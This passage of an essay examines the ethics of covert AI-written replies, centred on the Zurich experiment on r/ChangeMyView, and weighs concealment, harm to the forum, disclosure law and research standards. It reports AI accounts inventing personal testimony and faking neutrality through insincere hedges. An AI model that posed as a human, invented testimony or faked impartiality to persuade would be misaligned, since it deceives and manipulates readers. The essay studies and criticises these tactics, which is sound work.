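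A harder objection is that Reddit users are usually anonymous to each other anyway, and some lie about their lives. A man who pretends to be a trauma counselor deceives readers just as an AI account would, so false personas are wrong for a reason that has little to do with AI. But an anonymous commenter is still a person who can explain how she knows something and might change her mind. Reddit's checks reflect this distinction. Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human* reports that the company wants to know that a human is behind an account without learning who that human is. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, which suggests that the distinction affects what readers do.

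This premise also helps with the case of the tenant who pastes an AI-written reply under her own name. If she has read it, agrees with it and will defend it, a person is answering, much like someone who repeats a campaign's talking points. She is more like a covert bot the less of it she has read. If she also pastes an AI answer to every response, the original poster is in effect debating the assistant through her.

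### Does concealment take away a choice that matters?

A defender of covert replies can say that a good argument helps the reader no matter who wrote it. If the rent-control poster learns that sudden rent increases force children to change schools, she understands the issue better. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report similarly argued that any effect comes from the words and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway.

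This defense works for claims that readers can check or think through themselves, but not for testimony, which is only as reliable as the person giving it. Another commenter asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" would reflect real single Black parents or a remix of stereotypes. A reader who changes her view of rent caps because of a story about a family that never existed has learned nothing about rent caps, even if she ends up with the right opinion. Defenders also can't assume that covert replies contain good arguments, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

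The benefits of a good argument justify posting AI replies more than they justify hiding that an AI wrote them, because a reply labeled as AI-written can contain the same argument about schools.

Undisclosed AI replies can also waste a poster's time. Posters on r/ChangeMyView have to reply to their challengers, so someone may spend an evening writing careful answers because she hopes to reach the person on the other side. If she had known there was no such person, she might have stopped after one message. She loses that evening whether or not the replies change her mind, so measuring persuasion doesn't capture this harm.

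### Can a forum be harmed apart from its members?

Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the experiment had harmed r/ChangeMyView itself. She asked whether members would trust that they weren't engaging with bots and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. The moderators made a similar argument to the university, writing that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," as quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*.

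Individual consent can't cover everyone affected by undisclosed AI replies. Even if every poster who received one had signed a form in advance, silent readers would still have taken the replies for human opinion, and people who joined the following month would still wonder which old comments humans had written.

The experiment plausibly harmed trust in the forum, but the evidence is weak and the size of the harm is unknown, because nobody measured trust before and after. The moderators' announcement received about 1,500 comments, some of them about trust, but angry users who stay and comment may trust the forum almost as much as before.

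The researchers always planned to disclose the experiment, so they should have counted the effects of disclosure among its risks, even if the AI comments did no damage until the moderators revealed them. A political campaign that runs many accounts in one thread misleads readers even if no one discovers it, because they see agreement among strangers where there is only one operator. The Zurich accounts rarely commented twice in the same thread, so they mostly avoided this harm.

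It is also unclear who can consent for a forum. The nearly four million users of r/ChangeMyView did not elect the moderators who speak for them. Still, the moderators wrote and enforce the rules that members accept when they join, and the researchers had nobody better to ask.

### Does research need secrecy?

The best scientific reason for not disclosing that a reply is part of an experiment is that people may behave differently if they know. But a researcher can ask for general consent without revealing the details. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report cited the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argues that citizens can agree to keep war plans secret in general without seeing any particular plan. Researchers could similarly have asked the forum's members whether they would accept some deceptive comments for research. The commenter expected them to say no, but that would be a poor reason not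 to ask.

The experiments on labels further weaken the case for secrecy. Gallegos and colleagues found that telling readers an AI had written a message did not detectably change how much it persuaded them. If the same is true in online threads, the Zurich researchers could have labeled their comments and still learned how persuasive the arguments were. If a label would have made the comments much less persuasive, then the researchers changed some people's minds only by hiding that an AI had written them.

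The label experiments took place outside polarized threads, so they can't settle how much secrecy matters there. The researchers could fairly give this as a reason to run a field experiment. But measuring the effect of secrecy requires both labeled and unlabeled comments, and the Zurich experiment had no labeled ones, so it couldn't have measured that effect even if everything had gone to plan.

Opinions on whether colleges should pay athletes don't show whether readers care who wrote a comment, though some people conclude from the label results that readers don't care. People in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study thought worse of an organization that used a chatbot for political outreach. Secrecy may therefore do more to protect a campaign's reputation than to strengthen its arguments.

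An AI label would expose invented testimony, so this tactic depends on concealment more than the others do, which also makes it the hardest to justify.

### Insincere hedging

Labeling a reply as AI-written doesn't reveal its purpose. Suppose a landlords' association instructs an assistant to argue against rent caps while sounding undecided. The reply might read, "I can honestly see both sides, and I might be wrong, but caps probably hurt the families they're meant to help." Every hedge in it expresses a doubt that the association doesn't have. Such hedging is insincere because the poster uses it to look impartial while pursuing a fixed goal.

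In a similar comment, which Willison reproduces, one of the Zurich accounts introduced itself as "a center-right centrist who leans left on some issues" and then described a Hispanic wife whose relatives nearly all favored strict immigration control. The introduction presents the writer as a moderate with no side to defend, and the account then makes its argument through the invented relatives.

Posing as neutral can be effective because readers discount partisans. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about ChatGPT's political bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and an account that successfully fakes neutrality avoids that loss of persuasiveness. The accounts on r/ChangeMyView also usually conceded something to the poster while disagreeing, and it is hard to tell from the text alone which concessions were fair and which were made only to win the poster over.

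Human advocates often make tactical concessions, so it would be odd to condemn every AI reply that grants a point in order to win an argument. Whether the reply is objectionable depends on what it concedes. "Rent caps discourage some landlords from building" is useful to a reader if it is true, whatever the writer's motive for including it. "I haven't made up my mind" is a claim about the writer that the reader cannot check. People who read a lawyer's letter also know that she is paid to take a side, whereas someone reading a thread may not know that a polite stranger is arguing for one side.

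The hedges that assistants add by default are hard to judge. An "I think" may come from training that favors polite wording, and the person posting the reply may not have noticed it. She isn't trying to deceive anyone, but readers will still get the wrong idea of how sure she is. She can avoid this by deleting hedges she doesn't mean and adding any that the assistant left out.

A practical test is whether the poster would mind readers seeing the prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came close to running this test. Showing participants a chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect, while a plain AI label made no difference. A tenant who had asked for "a polite reply explaining why I support rent caps" would pass the test, but the landlords' association would not.

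Disclosure rules mostly don't address the purpose of a reply. Under California's law, an operator who clearly says that an account is a bot is not liable, even if the bot then pretends to be undecided. The EU *Guidelines* come closer by requiring agents to disclose whom they act for, but this doesn't cover text that a person pastes. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure requirements alone can't solve the problem and call for independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. An auditor with access to an account's full history could check, for example, whether its hedges nearly always fall on one side's claims, which a reader can't tell from a single comment.

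### Standards for research

Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future research guidelines include community consultation, openness about AI authorship and an explicit ban on false identities in debate forums. Existing oversight doesn't guarantee any of these. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of the Reddit papers it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Even researchers who don't intervene can cause distress. The same article describes a paper that Minna Lyons and her co-authors retracted after complaints, apologizing to the community they had studied.

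The EU's transparency rules exempt AI systems that researchers develop and use only for science, which leaves much of this to research ethics. Under the *Guidelines*, for example, a team studying whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation doesn't have to tell participants which one they are talking to. A covert experiment like the one in Zurich might qualify for the exemption today. But data protection law would still apply, and guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics from their posts would raise questions under it.

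Researchers can realistically consult a forum first, at least on r/ChangeMyView. Its moderators list the studies the forum has taken part in and say they are happy to help researchers who approach them before starting. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, points to existing guidance, including the Association of Internet Researchers' ethical guidelines.

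A right of refusal would distort the evidence, though. If researchers work only where moderators agree, they will learn most about forums that are relaxed about AI and least about the angry threads where covert replies might do the most damage. A company could also block a study to avoid embarrassing findings about its platform. Moderators and members bear the risks of an experiment, so their refusal should count for more than the company's, even though only the company is likely to take legal action.

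A ban on false personas would barely limit research on style, since researchers can compare hedged and plain wording without inventing a speaker. A forum that agreed to take part could display a notice saying that an AI would write some of the replies over the next three months. Researchers could then reply to posters who had opted in, keeping the argument the same but randomly varying whether it was calm or heated and whether it was hedged or plain, and label the AI comments afterward.

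The notice might make posters more resistant, which would reduce the effect of every version. The comparison between versions would still be fair unless posters watching for AI replies suspected the calm, hedged ones more than the others. Researchers could check for this by asking posters which replies they thought an AI had written, before marking the comments.
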